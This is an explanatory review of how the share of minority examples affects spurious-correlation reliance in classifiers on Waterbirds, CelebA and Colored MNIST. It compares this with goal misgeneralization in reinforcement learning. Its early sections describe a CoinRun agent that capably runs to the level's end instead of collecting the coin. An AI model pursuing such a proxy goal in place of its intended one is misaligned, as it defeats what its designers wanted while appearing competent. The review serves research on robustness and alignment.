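# Minority-group fraction and spurious correlations in supervised learning, compared with ambiguous goals in reinforcement learning

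## Spurious features, minority groups and proxy goals

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association between a property of the input and the correct answer that holds across most of the training data, even though the property does not determine the answer. Models trained on such data often rely on the property and fail where the association breaks. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) list shortcuts, dataset biases, group robustness and simplicity bias among the names for this problem. Similarly, a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error to collect reward, may end up pursuing something that only accompanied the reward during training. In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, experimenters can set the share of examples that break the association and measure how far the model still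 relies on it. It is an open question whether those measurements carry over to learned goals.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset for training classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A network can label 95% of these training images correctly from the background alone. A network that learns to do this will label a gull in a bamboo forest as a landbird.

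In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. The agent still played well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going to the end had required the same behaviour on every training level, so training did not distinguish between the two goals.

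### Groups and accuracy

The core feature is the property of the input that determines the correct label, here the bird. The spurious feature, here the background, matches the label in most training examples but does not determine it. A group is the set of all examples with the same label, y, and the same value of the spurious feature, a, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. In the two minority groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, the spurious feature does not match the label. The other two are the majority groups. The minority fraction, m, is the share of training examples in minority groups, and the correlation strength is the share in which the spurious feature matches the label, or 1 − m. Researchers who work with text more often use the term counterexamples for training examples that break the spurious correlation.

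Ordinary training takes no account of groups. Its technical name is empirical risk minimization (ERM), and it looks for the model parameters θ that minimize the average loss over the n training examples:

average loss = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the model's prediction for the input xᵢ gets further from the label yᵢ. Splitting the sum into majority and minority examples shows where the minority fraction enters:

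average loss = (1 − m) × (average majority loss) + m × (average minority loss)

With m at 5%, a rise in the minority loss costs the objective one nineteenth of what the same rise in the majority loss would cost. Average accuracy has the same weights built in, so it can hide a complete failure on the minority groups. Worst-group accuracy removes the weights:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct predictions in g ÷ examples in g)

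In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) report the highest error rate in any group, which equals one minus the worst-group accuracy.

Suppose a classifier uses only the background, and 1,000 test images have the same proportions as the training data, with the two kinds of bird equally common.

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
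|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water (majority) | 475 | 475 | 100% |
| Waterbird on land (minority) | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Landbird on water (minority) | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Landbird on land (majority) | 475 | 475 | 100% |
| All images | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

In this invented table, the average accuracy is 95% and the worst-group accuracy is 0%. Real networks come close to this. Sagawa and colleagues trained one ERM model for a single pass over the Waterbirds training data, and it had an average test accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%.

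The average also depends on the make-up of the test set. On four groups of equal size, the background classifier scores 50%, which could be mistaken for random guessing. The paper *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports an average across groups of about 50% with a worst group near 0%, and interprets this as near-perfect accuracy on the majority groups and complete failure on the minority ones. The Waterbirds test set is also balanced across backgrounds. The 93.8% above is high only because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the skewed training set. Average accuracies from different papers are therefore hard to compare without knowing how each was weighted, a problem that worst-group accuracy does not have.

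### One quantity in several units

The literature has no agreed measure of how strong a spurious correlation is. Sagawa and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, use the majority fraction, 1 − m. *Causal Effect Regularization* (2023) calls the same quantity κ and defines it as the probability that y equals a. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, express it as a percentage, so their "100%" data contain no minority examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, use the minority fraction, λ, which they call the strength of the correlation even though a lower λ means a stronger correlation. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) uses the imbalance ratio, which is the number of majority examples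 divided by the number of minority examples, or (1 − m)/m.

Then there is the ordinary correlation coefficient. For binary, balanced data it follows from m in two steps. Code the label and the spurious feature as +1 or −1, with both values equally common in each. Both variables then have mean 0 and variance 1, so their correlation is simply the average of the product y × a. That product is +1 for every majority example and −1 for every minority example, which gives

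correlation coefficient = (1 − m) × 1 + m × (−1) = 1 − 2m

| Minority fraction m | Correlation strength 1 − m | Imbalance ratio (1 − m)/m | Correlation coefficient 1 − 2m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 80% | 4 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 90% | 9 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 95% | 19 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 99% | 99 | 0.98 |
| 0% | 100% | infinite | 1 |

A "95% correlation" in this literature is thus a coefficient of 0.90, and a "50% correlation" is no correlation. Going from 5% to 1% minority examples moves the coefficient by 0.08 but multiplies the imbalance ratio by more than five. The choice of unit therefore affects the shape of a dose-response curve, which plots worst-group accuracy (or some other measure of reliance on the spurious feature) against the minority fraction. A curve that falls steeply on one axis may slope gently when the same results are plotted in another unit.

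The formula 1 − 2m requires balanced labels, but about three quarters of the training images in Waterbirds show landbirds. The minority fraction is still 5%, but the group sizes that Kirichenko and colleagues list (3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057) give a correlation coefficient of 0.87 instead of 0.90. This gap is small, but it would widen as one label became rarer.

### Fraction and number

None of these units measures the number of minority examples. Sagawa and colleagues report that the smallest group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images (1.2%). In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is the label and gender the spurious feature, they report that the smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 of 162,770 (0.9%). CelebA's smallest group is thus a smaller fraction of its training set but has about 25 times as many examples.

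The two quantities likely have different effects. The fraction sets the weight of minority examples in the average loss. Copying every example in a dataset once doubles n but leaves m and the ERM objective exactly the same. Collecting twice as much fresh data in the same proportions also leaves m the same, but it gives the model twice as many distinct minority examples to learn from.

Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, prove a result about the number. They give a learner n_maj majority and n_min minority examples, test it on an even mixture of the two groups, and ask how far above the lowest possible error the best algorithm must land on the least favourable data. In one dimension, and when the minority group is simply an under-represented class, the answer is at least

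1 / (600 × n_min^(1/3))

The bound does not depend on the number of majority examples. A learner with unlimited majority examples would know the majority class perfectly but still be unsure whether the minority class is more or less likely at a given input. Having eight times as many minority examples halves the bound. The same rate holds for groups that differ in their inputs, provided those inputs overlap little. This is a worst-case limit on what any algorithm could learn, and it does not determine which feature a particular network will learn when both are available.

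Experiments seldom vary the minority group's share of the training set separately from its count. Sagawa and colleagues keep the training set at 3,000 examples in their simulations, so lowering the minority fraction m from 10% to 1% also cuts the minority examples from 300 to 30. *Causal Effect Regularization* describes a design that fixes the size of the majority group and varies the size of the minority group to give κ values from 0.5 to 0.99. The minority count shrinks by a factor of 99 across that range. Neither design can show by itself whether the share or the count caused the effect. To separate them, an experimenter has to change the size of the dataset at a constant minority fraction, or add majority examples while keeping the minority count fixed.

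### Rewards, levels and goals

Reinforcement learning has no labels. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A reward function assigns these numbers; in CoinRun it gives 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. The agent's policy is its rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward over an episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

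return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A level is one configuration of the environment, such as a layout of platforms, enemies and the coin. Standard training draws levels from a fixed distribution and adjusts the policy to raise the average return over them, much as ERM lowers the average loss over examples.

In this vocabulary a goal is a reward function. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work with two of them. The intended goal supplies the reward in training. A proxy goal is a second reward function that favours nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal on most training levels and quite different behaviour in some new situations. To say where the two part, the paper uses regret:

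regret of a policy on a level = best possible return on that level − return of the policy

On a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, so its regret is zero. On a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has regret, measured by the intended goal, above a chosen constant C. The definition doesn't require this of every such policy, because an agent heading for the end of a level may touch the coin by accident.

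Ignoring discounting, a policy that always runs to the end of the level earns 10 and has no regret when the coin is there. If the coin is on a ledge off its path, the policy earns 0 and has a regret of 10. When ledge levels make up 5% of training, the policy still averages 9.5 out of a possible 10. The calculation is the same as in the bird table.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent acts capably in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal, so an agent that falls into the first pit has failed in some other way. Under Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, the reward in the new environment is low, and the agent's behaviour is better explained as the pursuit of some reward function than as the output of a policy that optimizes nothing. Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is correct, as in the coin game, where the agent is rewarded if and only if it collects the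 coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) separates it from goal misspecification, in which the designers' training objective fails to capture what they want.

### The proposed parallel

Put side by side, the two sets of definitions suggest a mapping.

| Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Core feature | Intended goal |
| Spurious feature | Proxy goal |
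| Minority example | Distinguishing level |
| Minority fraction m | Share of distinguishing levels in training, α |
| Worst-group accuracy | Return on distinguishing levels |

Parts of this comparison are already in the literature. Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralization can resemble the problem supervised models have with unreliable features. Abdel Sadek and colleagues liken it to shortcut learning, except that the shortcut is a reward function rather than a policy. They assume that the reward is trustworthy on the rare levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, as work on spurious correlations assumes trustworthy labels. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) takes its group definitions directly from that work and applies them to agents trained with reinforcement learning to choose between a web search and a Python interpreter, with a textual cue as the spurious feature.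 That cue concerns the agent's choice of tool for a question rather than its goal.

The hypothesis is that return on distinguishing levels rises with α roughly as worst-group accuracy rises with m, and that remedies that work in one setting also work in the other. Similar definitions do not guarantee this. The hypothesis would be wrong if agents dropped the proxy goal at shares where classifiers keep the spurious feature, or the reverse. It would also be wrong if giving more weight to the rare cases helped classifiers but not agents.

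In a two-class problem, accuracy far below 50% on a group is hard to explain except by reliance on a misleading feature. In reinforcement learning, a return of zero on a level that separates the intended goal from a proxy may only mean that the agent could not play the level, so any comparison needs a separate check of competence. The comparison also needs to specify the proxy. Placing the coin halfway along a CoinRun level separates "get the coin" from "go to the end", but it does not separate "move right" from "reach the wall", and an agent could have learned either.

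## Waterbirds and CelebA: accuracy at different minority fractions

Waterbirds images are composites, so an experimenter can put any bird on any background and choose the minority fraction freely. CelebA consists of real photographs, so an experimenter can change its minority fraction only by leaving images out. Waterbirds therefore gives the better dose-response curve, although the curve has only three points.

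### The make-up of Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues took their birds from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, a photograph collection that gives each bird's species and pixel outline. They labelled seabirds (such as gulls, puffins and albatrosses) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds were oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds were bamboo and broadleaf forests, all from Places, a collection of scene photographs. They balanced the backgrounds in the test set because the training proportions would have left too few birds in the rare groups to measure accuracy on them.

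| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land (majority) | 3,498 | 73% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on water (majority) | 1,057 | 22% | 642 |
| Landbirds on water (minority) | 184 | 4% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 56 | 1% | 642 |
| All | 4,795 | 100% | 5,794 |

The two minority groups together have 240 training images, or 5%. Kirichenko and colleagues give the same four training counts but assign 3,498 to waterbirds on water and 56 to landbirds on water, which is almost certainly a mistake. Sagawa and colleagues identify the group of 56 as waterbirds on land, and so does *Out of Spuriousity* (2024), which also lists 184 landbirds on water. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports that landbirds on land make up 73% of the training set, which matches 3,498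 of 4,795 images.

The minority fraction is 5% either way, but the assignment affects what worst-group accuracy measures. Waterbirds on land are hard to classify both because forest backgrounds usually go with landbirds and because waterbirds are the rarer class. A network that favoured the more common label would do badly on this group even if it ignored the background, so low worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is partly due to class imbalance.

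### Three correlation strengths

Kirichenko and colleagues made versions of Waterbirds at three correlation strengths. For the 50% version, they replaced the backgrounds of as few images as possible, which works out to about 2,160. For the 100% version, they discarded the minority images. The three training sets therefore contain nearly the same birds. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on each set with ERM for 50 passes, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then tested each trained network on ordinary composites and on the same birds against plain grey.

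| Training data | Minority images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, background removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% correlation strength | about 2,400 | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% correlation strength | about 240 | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% correlation strength | 0 | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | none (no backgrounds) | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Raising the share of minority images from 0% to 5% adds 35 points of worst-group accuracy, and raising it from 5% to 50% adds another 18. The gain per percentage point of minority images is about 7 points in the first range and about 0.4 in the second.

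The values in the last column hardly change. A network that classifies only 38.4% of its worst group correctly on ordinary images gets 94% right when the background is removed, almost as many as a network trained on balanced data. The minority fraction therefore has little effect on how well the network learns to recognise birds, and mostly affects how much the background can outweigh the bird in the network's predictions.

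The network in the bottom row was trained only on birds against grey, so it could not have learned from those data that water goes with waterbirds, yet its worst-group accuracy falls to 75.2% on ordinary images. Perhaps the unfamiliar backgrounds interfere with its classifications, or perhaps the pretrained weights already link some birds to some scenes. A score in the mid-seventies therefore does not prove that a network learned a spurious correlation from its training set. Comparing the 50% and 95% networks is safer, since both were trained on images with backgrounds throughout.

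Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, training networks to classify the background, with the bird as the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was 93.2%, 77.4% and 36.1% at the same three correlation strengths, and all three networks were about 93% accurate on images with the bird removed. On these numbers, a spurious bird reduces accuracy about as much as a spurious background does.

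A later result casts doubt on that symmetry. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) reports ERM worst-group accuracy of 37.9% on the standard task at 100% correlation strength, close to the 38.4% above, but 62.7% on the inverted task, 27 points higher than Kirichenko and colleagues found. The results from Kirichenko and colleagues also hint at asymmetry. A network trained on empty scenes lost less than one point when birds appeared in them, whereas the network trained on birds against grey lost 20 points when scenes appeared behind the birds.

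### Adding up bird and background

A classifier's last layer computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the class with the higher logit wins. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the logits for whole test images with the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. They found that

logit(whole image) ≈ logit(bird alone) + logit

They call this logit additivity and take it to mean that the network processes the two features almost independently and combines them only at the end.

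An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that a positive total means "waterbird", and that a certain gull contributes +2, a water background +3 and a forest background −3. The gull scores +5 on water, so the network classifies it correctly, but it scores −1 in a forest, so the network misclassifies it as a landbird. On a grey background that contributes nothing, the gull scores +2 and the network is right. If the background terms were half as large, the gull in the forest would score +0.5, and the network would classify it correctly without having learned anything more about gulls.

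On this account, accuracy on a minority group is the share of its birds for which evidence from the bird outweighs evidence from the background. This fits the table above, where the bird-only scores stay level while the ordinary scores fall sharply. It also suggests that retraining only the last layer might be enough.

Independent evidence for the background term comes from *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021), which gave Waterbirds-trained networks pictures of scenery without birds. On average, the networks labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. But the evidence for additivity itself is a set of scatter plots from a network trained on Waterbirds, where the birds are cut-outs with no physical connection to the scene. More entangled features, such as hair and face in a portrait,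 may be less additive.

### CelebA and blond hair

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) gives the training counts for CelebA, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44% |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41% |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14% |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 1% |

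Hair colour is less strongly correlated with gender in CelebA than bird type is with background in Waterbirds (the correlation coefficients are 0.31 and 0.87). A classifier that called all women blond and all men not blond would be right on only 55% of the CelebA images, because most of the women are not blond either. If all the images it got wrong were counted as minority examples, the minority fraction would be 45%. But researchers usually treat blond men as the only minority group, which gives a minority fraction of 1%.

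In CelebA, about one woman in four is blond but only one man in 49, so "not blond" is a very safe guess for a man and a fairly safe one for a woman. Waterbirds and CelebA therefore don't belong on one dose-response curve, even though papers often report them side by side. *HSFM* (2026) avoids this problem by reducing CelebA to 5,000 blond women, 5,000 non-blond men and 100 images in each of the other two groups. That version has two minority groups, like Waterbirds, and a minority fraction of 2%, defined the same way.

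CelebA has other spurious features besides gender. *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) reports that blond people in CelebA are more than 1.5 times as likely as others to have wavy hair. More than 8% of non-blond people are bald or wear a hat, compared with only about 0.05% of blond people. A classifier that fails on blond men may do so partly because their hair is short or straight.

Networks can easily learn to predict gender in CelebA. When *Attention IoU* (2025) trained networks to predict all 40 of the dataset's attributes, gender had a normalized average precision of 0.994 out of 1, second only to eyeglasses. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, however, calls gender arguably the most complex spurious feature among its datasets, and expects networks to rely on it less because they would have to weigh many facial details.

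Kirichenko and colleagues trained ERM networks on both datasets with and without the minority groups. These runs are separate from the ones in the three-point curve and used 100 passes over Waterbirds instead of 50.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, all groups | Worst-group accuracy, no minority groups | Average accuracy, all groups | Average accuracy, no minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 31.9% | 98.1% | 96.0% |
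| CelebA | 46.9% | 21.7% | 95.3% | 95.2% |

Leaving out blond men, who make up less than 1% of CelebA, lowers worst-group accuracy by 25 points and average accuracy by 0.1 points. CelebA has almost six times as many minority images as Waterbirds and a far weaker correlation overall, but its worst-group accuracy is 28 points lower. Neither the number of minority images nor the correlation coefficient can predict worst-group accuracy on a new dataset.

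Nobody seems to have published a table of CelebA worst-group accuracy over a whole series of minority fractions. *Attention IoU* comes closest. It retrained networks on subsets with different correlations between blond hair and gender, keeping the training set the same size, to study which parts of the image the networks attend to. Ming and colleagues used grey hair as the label and compared correlation strengths of about 80% and 70%. They did not test lower correlations because the training groups would have become too small.

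### How far the set-up changes the numbers

The figures so far come mostly from one research group and a few training recipes. The table below puts them next to other ERM results on Waterbirds. Weight decay penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for a network to memorize individual images.

| Source | Set-up | Worst-group accuracy at 95% | Worst-group accuracy at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Pretrained, 50 passes | 73.8% | 38.4% |
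| Kirichenko and colleagues | Pretrained, 100 passes | 74.9% | 31.9% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Same, ten times the weight decay | 24.1% | – |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | No pretraining | 6.9% | – |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Pretrained, default weight decay | 60.0% | – |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Pretrained, 10,000 times the default | 21.3% | – |
| *Invariance Pair Guidance* | ERM baseline | – | 37.9% |

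Pretraining makes the largest difference. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at 95% correlation strength is 6.9%, far below what a pretrained network gets with no minority examples. Kirichenko and colleagues say this is because 4,795 images are too few to learn good visual features from scratch. On CelebA, which has 162,770 images, removing pretraining only lowers worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 39.8%. The Waterbirds curve therefore describes networks that could already recognise many objects before they were trained on Waterbirds.

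Weight decay matters because an ordinary network can memorize the rare examples in its training data. With the default setting, Sagawa and colleagues' network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, and got 60.0% on the worst group at test time. With the very strong penalty, it could no longer fit every image. ERM fails on the rare cases first, so worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% in testing, while average test accuracy dropped by less than two points. Stopping after a single pass had a similar effect, which explains the 6.7% in the previous section.

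The 24.1% is harder to explain. According to the paper's appendix, that run used the same learning rate, weight decay, batch size and image augmentation (random cropping and flipping) as the run that scored 73.8%. The only stated difference is that it trained for 100 passes instead of 50. Without augmentation, the same weight decay gave 66.4%, and the other six Waterbirds recipes in the paper all gave between 69.5% and 76.5%. Longer training may have lowered the score by about 50 points, this may have been one unlucky run (the paper gives no spread for the figure), or one of the listed settings may be a misprint. Results on CelebA varied much less, with averages from 40.6% to 46.9% over four recipes.

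Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, report ERM scores of 64.9% at 95% correlation and 46.4% at 100%. Removing the minority examples thus lowered the score by 18.5 points in their experiments, compared with 35 to 43 points in those of Kirichenko and colleagues. Some of this difference may be noise, since their score at 100% had a standard deviation of 6.9 points between runs. They also took the 95% and 100% datasets from different earlier papers, so the datasets may differ in more than the minority fraction.

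Worst-group accuracy depends on which images are chosen, even when the training recipe and group sizes are fixed. *Mind the Tail* (2026) trains on selected subsets of Waterbirds. An ordinary random subset gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%. A random subset with the same group composition as the paper's own selection, in which 18.8% of the images are minority examples, gave 63.7%. Filling the same group quotas with easy images gave 64.0%, but filling them with difficult images gave 52.2%, which cancelled the benefit of having more minority examples.

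### What two or three points can support

In all of these experiments, worst-group accuracy is lower when there are fewer minority examples. The curve from Kirichenko and colleagues also suggests diminishing returns. Raising the minority fraction from 0 to 5% closes about two thirds of the gap between the 100% and 50% networks on the standard task, and 72% of it on the inverted one. Measurement error is too small to explain the difference between this stretch and the rest of the curve, since chance alone gives a standard error of less than two points on the 642 test images of waterbirds on land.

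CelebA results are noisier because the test set has only 180 blond men. Each photograph changes accuracy on this group by more than half a percentage point, and an accuracy of 46.9% has a standard error of 3.7 points. The variation that papers report between training runs doesn't include this sampling error, because every run is tested on the same 180 photographs. Small differences between CelebA results therefore probably mean little.

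Ming and colleagues tested intermediate correlation strengths, using a different measure. They trained smaller networks on Waterbirds with correlations of 50%, 70% and 90%, then measured how often the networks failed to flag scenery without birds as unfamiliar. The error rates were 59.9%, 74.2% and 74.4%, respectively. Each figure has a standard deviation of 12 to 13 points over four runs, so the data are compatible with either a steady rise or a rise followed by a plateau.

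It is also unclear how much more researchers can learn from these benchmarks. Liu and colleagues trained and tested ERM on birds with the background removed and got 85.6% on the worst group. Several published methods score higher than that on ordinary Waterbirds images, which Liu and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting to the benchmark. But their reference score may be low, since the bird-only network of Kirichenko and colleagues scored 95.5%, above every method in that comparison. A more basic concern is that the Waterbirds validation set, which researchers use to choose their settings, is balanced like the test set. *Out of Spuriousity* notes that tuning on it therefore gives any method information about the test distribution. Sagawa and colleagues warn that in practice the validation data might be as skewed as the training data, which would make tuning harder.

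Both datasets are still widely used, including in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026). There is little evidence on larger pretrained models. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) found large accuracy gaps between Waterbirds groups of the same class in CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. Pretraining at CLIP's scale therefore does not remove the problem, but the result can't be plotted against minority fraction, because nobody set the share of waterbirds on land in CLIP's pretraining data. No curve of accuracy against minority fraction seems to exist for the large pretrained models of 2025 and 2026.

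The biggest gap in the measurements is between 0% and 5%, where the curve is steepest. As the number of minority images goes from 0 to 240, worst-group accuracy might climb steadily, jump after the first two dozen and then level off, or stay near 38% until there are 200. All three curves would pass through the measured points.

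## Colored MNIST and Dominoes: curves from no correlation to a perfect one

Experiments on synthetic images of digits include a few minority fractions between 0% and 5%, where the Waterbirds curve has no points. MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training, and researchers can colour the digits so that colour matches the label as often as they like. Training a network on these images takes little compute, so researchers can practically train a new one at each correlation strength.

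### Several datasets with one name

At least three quite different datasets go by the name Colored MNIST.

| Version | Classes | Labels | Share of training images whose colour matches the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-class | Pairs of digits (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on) | Correct | 20% to 100% |
| Ten-class | Single digits | Correct | 80% to 99.5% |
| Two-class | 0–4 and 5–9 | A quarter flipped | 80% in one half of the data, 90% in the other |

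The five-class version comes from Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) in *Correct-N-Contrast*. Each class has its own colour, and a chosen fraction of its training images have that colour. The test images have random colours. Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023) used the ten-class version in *Signal is Harder to Learn than Bias*. Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) built the two-class version in *Invariant Risk Minimization* to test a training method that looks for features whose relation to the label is the same across several datasets. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) adds three variants, including one that keeps or drops images depending on whether their colour matches their label.

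### When shape is less reliable than colour

Arjovsky and colleagues gave each image a preliminary label based on its digit, flipped that label with probability 25%, and then coloured the image red or green to match the resulting label at a rate that differed between datasets. The colour disagrees with the label in 20% and 10% of images in the two training sets, which they call environments, and in 90% of images in the test set.

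If the two environments are the same size, colour disagrees with the label in 15% of the training images. Shape disagrees with it in 25%, because of the flipped labels. The flips are independent, so multiplying the probabilities gives the share of each kind of image.

| | Colour matches the label | Colour does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Shape matches the label | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| Shape does not match | 21.25% | 3.75% |

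Shape and colour predict different labels in 32.5% of the images, and colour is right in about two thirds of those. Predicting from colour alone therefore gives the fewest training errors, and more data in the same proportions would not change this. Shape predicts the label better only when colour disagrees with the label in more than 25% of images.

In the five-class version, shape indicates the correct label in every image where colour is wrong, so each counterexample is evidence for using shape. A rule based on shape makes no errors, and even one counterexample is enough to make it better than a rule based on colour. In the two-class version, a quarter of the counterexamples to colour are also counterexamples to shape, and images where only shape is wrong outnumber those where only colour is wrong, so a rule based on colour makes fewer errors. A network that relies on colour has therefore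 found the best solution to its training problem in the two-class version but missed it in the five-class version.

Arjovsky and colleagues report that ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in testing. No rule based only on shape and colour could exceed 85% in training, so the network must also have memorized some images. The best possible test accuracy from shape alone is 75%, and a network trained on greyscale versions of the images reached 73.0%. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) reports that each training environment had 30,000 images, so there were about 9,000 counterexamples in total. Even with this many counterexamples, colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, and the network mostly ignored shape.

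Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (*Accuracy on the wrong line*, 2024) varied the share of flipped labels in a two-class version of Colored MNIST and trained networks until they fitted every training image. With few flipped labels, networks that did better on data like the training set also did better on a test set with clean labels and a weaker colour correlation. With many, the relationship reversed. They found the same reversal on satellite photographs with noisy labels, but only among networks that had fitted the training set perfectly, so memorizing wrong labels seems to be part of the cause. Results from the two-class version therefore do not belong on the same dose-response curve as results from clean data, even at the same minority fraction.

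### The five-class curve

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on the five-class version at six correlation strengths, starting from random weights and making five passes over the data. They held out 10% of MNIST for validation, which left about 54,000 training images. Five classes with four wrong colours each make 20 minority groups. The counts below are calculated from these numbers, and the accuracies are averages over three runs.

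| Correlation strength | Minority fraction | Counterexamples | Per minority group | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (no correlation) | 80% | 43,200 | 2,160 | 94.5% ± 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10,800 | 540 | 85.1% ± 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5,400 | 270 | 66.0% ± 7.2 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 2,700 | 135 | 40.8% ± 3.6 |
| 0.995 | 0.5% | 270 | 13 or 14 | 0.0% ± 0.0 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.0% ± 0.0 |

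With five colours, a random colour matches the label one time in five, so a correlation strength of 20% means no correlation, compared with 50% for two colours. If m is the minority fraction, the counterpart of the correlation coefficient is 1 − 1.25m for five balanced classes and 1 − 2m for two. A minority fraction of 5% therefore gives 0.94 with five classes and 0.90 with two.

Worst-group accuracy is zero at minority fractions of 0% and 0.5%, rises quickly after that, and levels off above 20%. The rise is steepest somewhere between 0.5% and 5%, where each additional percentage point of counterexamples adds an average of 9 points of accuracy. The gain per percentage point falls to 5 points between 5% and 10%, about 2 between 10% and 20%, and less than 0.2 between 20% and 80%. On a logarithmic scale of minority fraction, the steepest measured stretch is between 5% and 10%, where doubling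 the fraction adds 25 points. Accuracy may have stayed at zero well past 0.5%, in which case the true curve rises more sharply than the average suggests.

The first 270 counterexamples had no effect on the worst group. Waterbirds could have a similar threshold, but its curve starts at 38% instead of zero, so the comparison is uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues also found that ERM's worst-group accuracy falls as the correlation grows. To find out why, they measured the mutual information between the network's last hidden layer and both the digit class and the colour, which is how much the layer's output reveals about each. As the correlation strengthened, information about colour rose and information about the digit fell. On Waterbirds, by contrast, accuracy on birds without backgrounds hardly changed with the minority fraction. Stronger correlations on Colored MNIST therefore seem to weaken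 what the network learns about the digit, as well as giving colour more influence. Some information about the digit survives, since retraining the last layer recovers much of the lost accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also measured an alignment loss, the average distance between the layer's outputs for two images of the same class in different colours. They proved that, with probability 1 − δ, every class satisfies

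worst-group loss − average loss ≤ B × C₁ × (alignment loss) + C₂ × √(8 log(G/δ) / n)

B limits the size of the last layer's weights, C₁ limits how quickly the loss can change, C₂ is the largest possible loss, G is the number of groups in the class, and n is the number of training images in its smallest group. The last term depends on the number of minority examples, not their share. For five groups and δ = 5%, this term is about half of C₂ when n is 135. It exceeds C₂ when n is 13 or 14, so the theorem guarantees nothing at a correlation strength of 0.995. This fits the zero in the table, though it doesn't prove that a network must fail there.

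### Ten classes, and as little as 0.5%

Researchers who develop debiasing methods usually work with strong correlations. Vandenhirtz and colleagues compared ordinary training with three debiasing methods on two datasets, with shares of conflicting images (their term for counterexamples) from 0.5% to 20%. The second dataset, Corrupted CIFAR-10, contains photographs of ten kinds of object. The spurious feature is the type of image damage, such as fog or pixelation, and each class usually appears with its own type.

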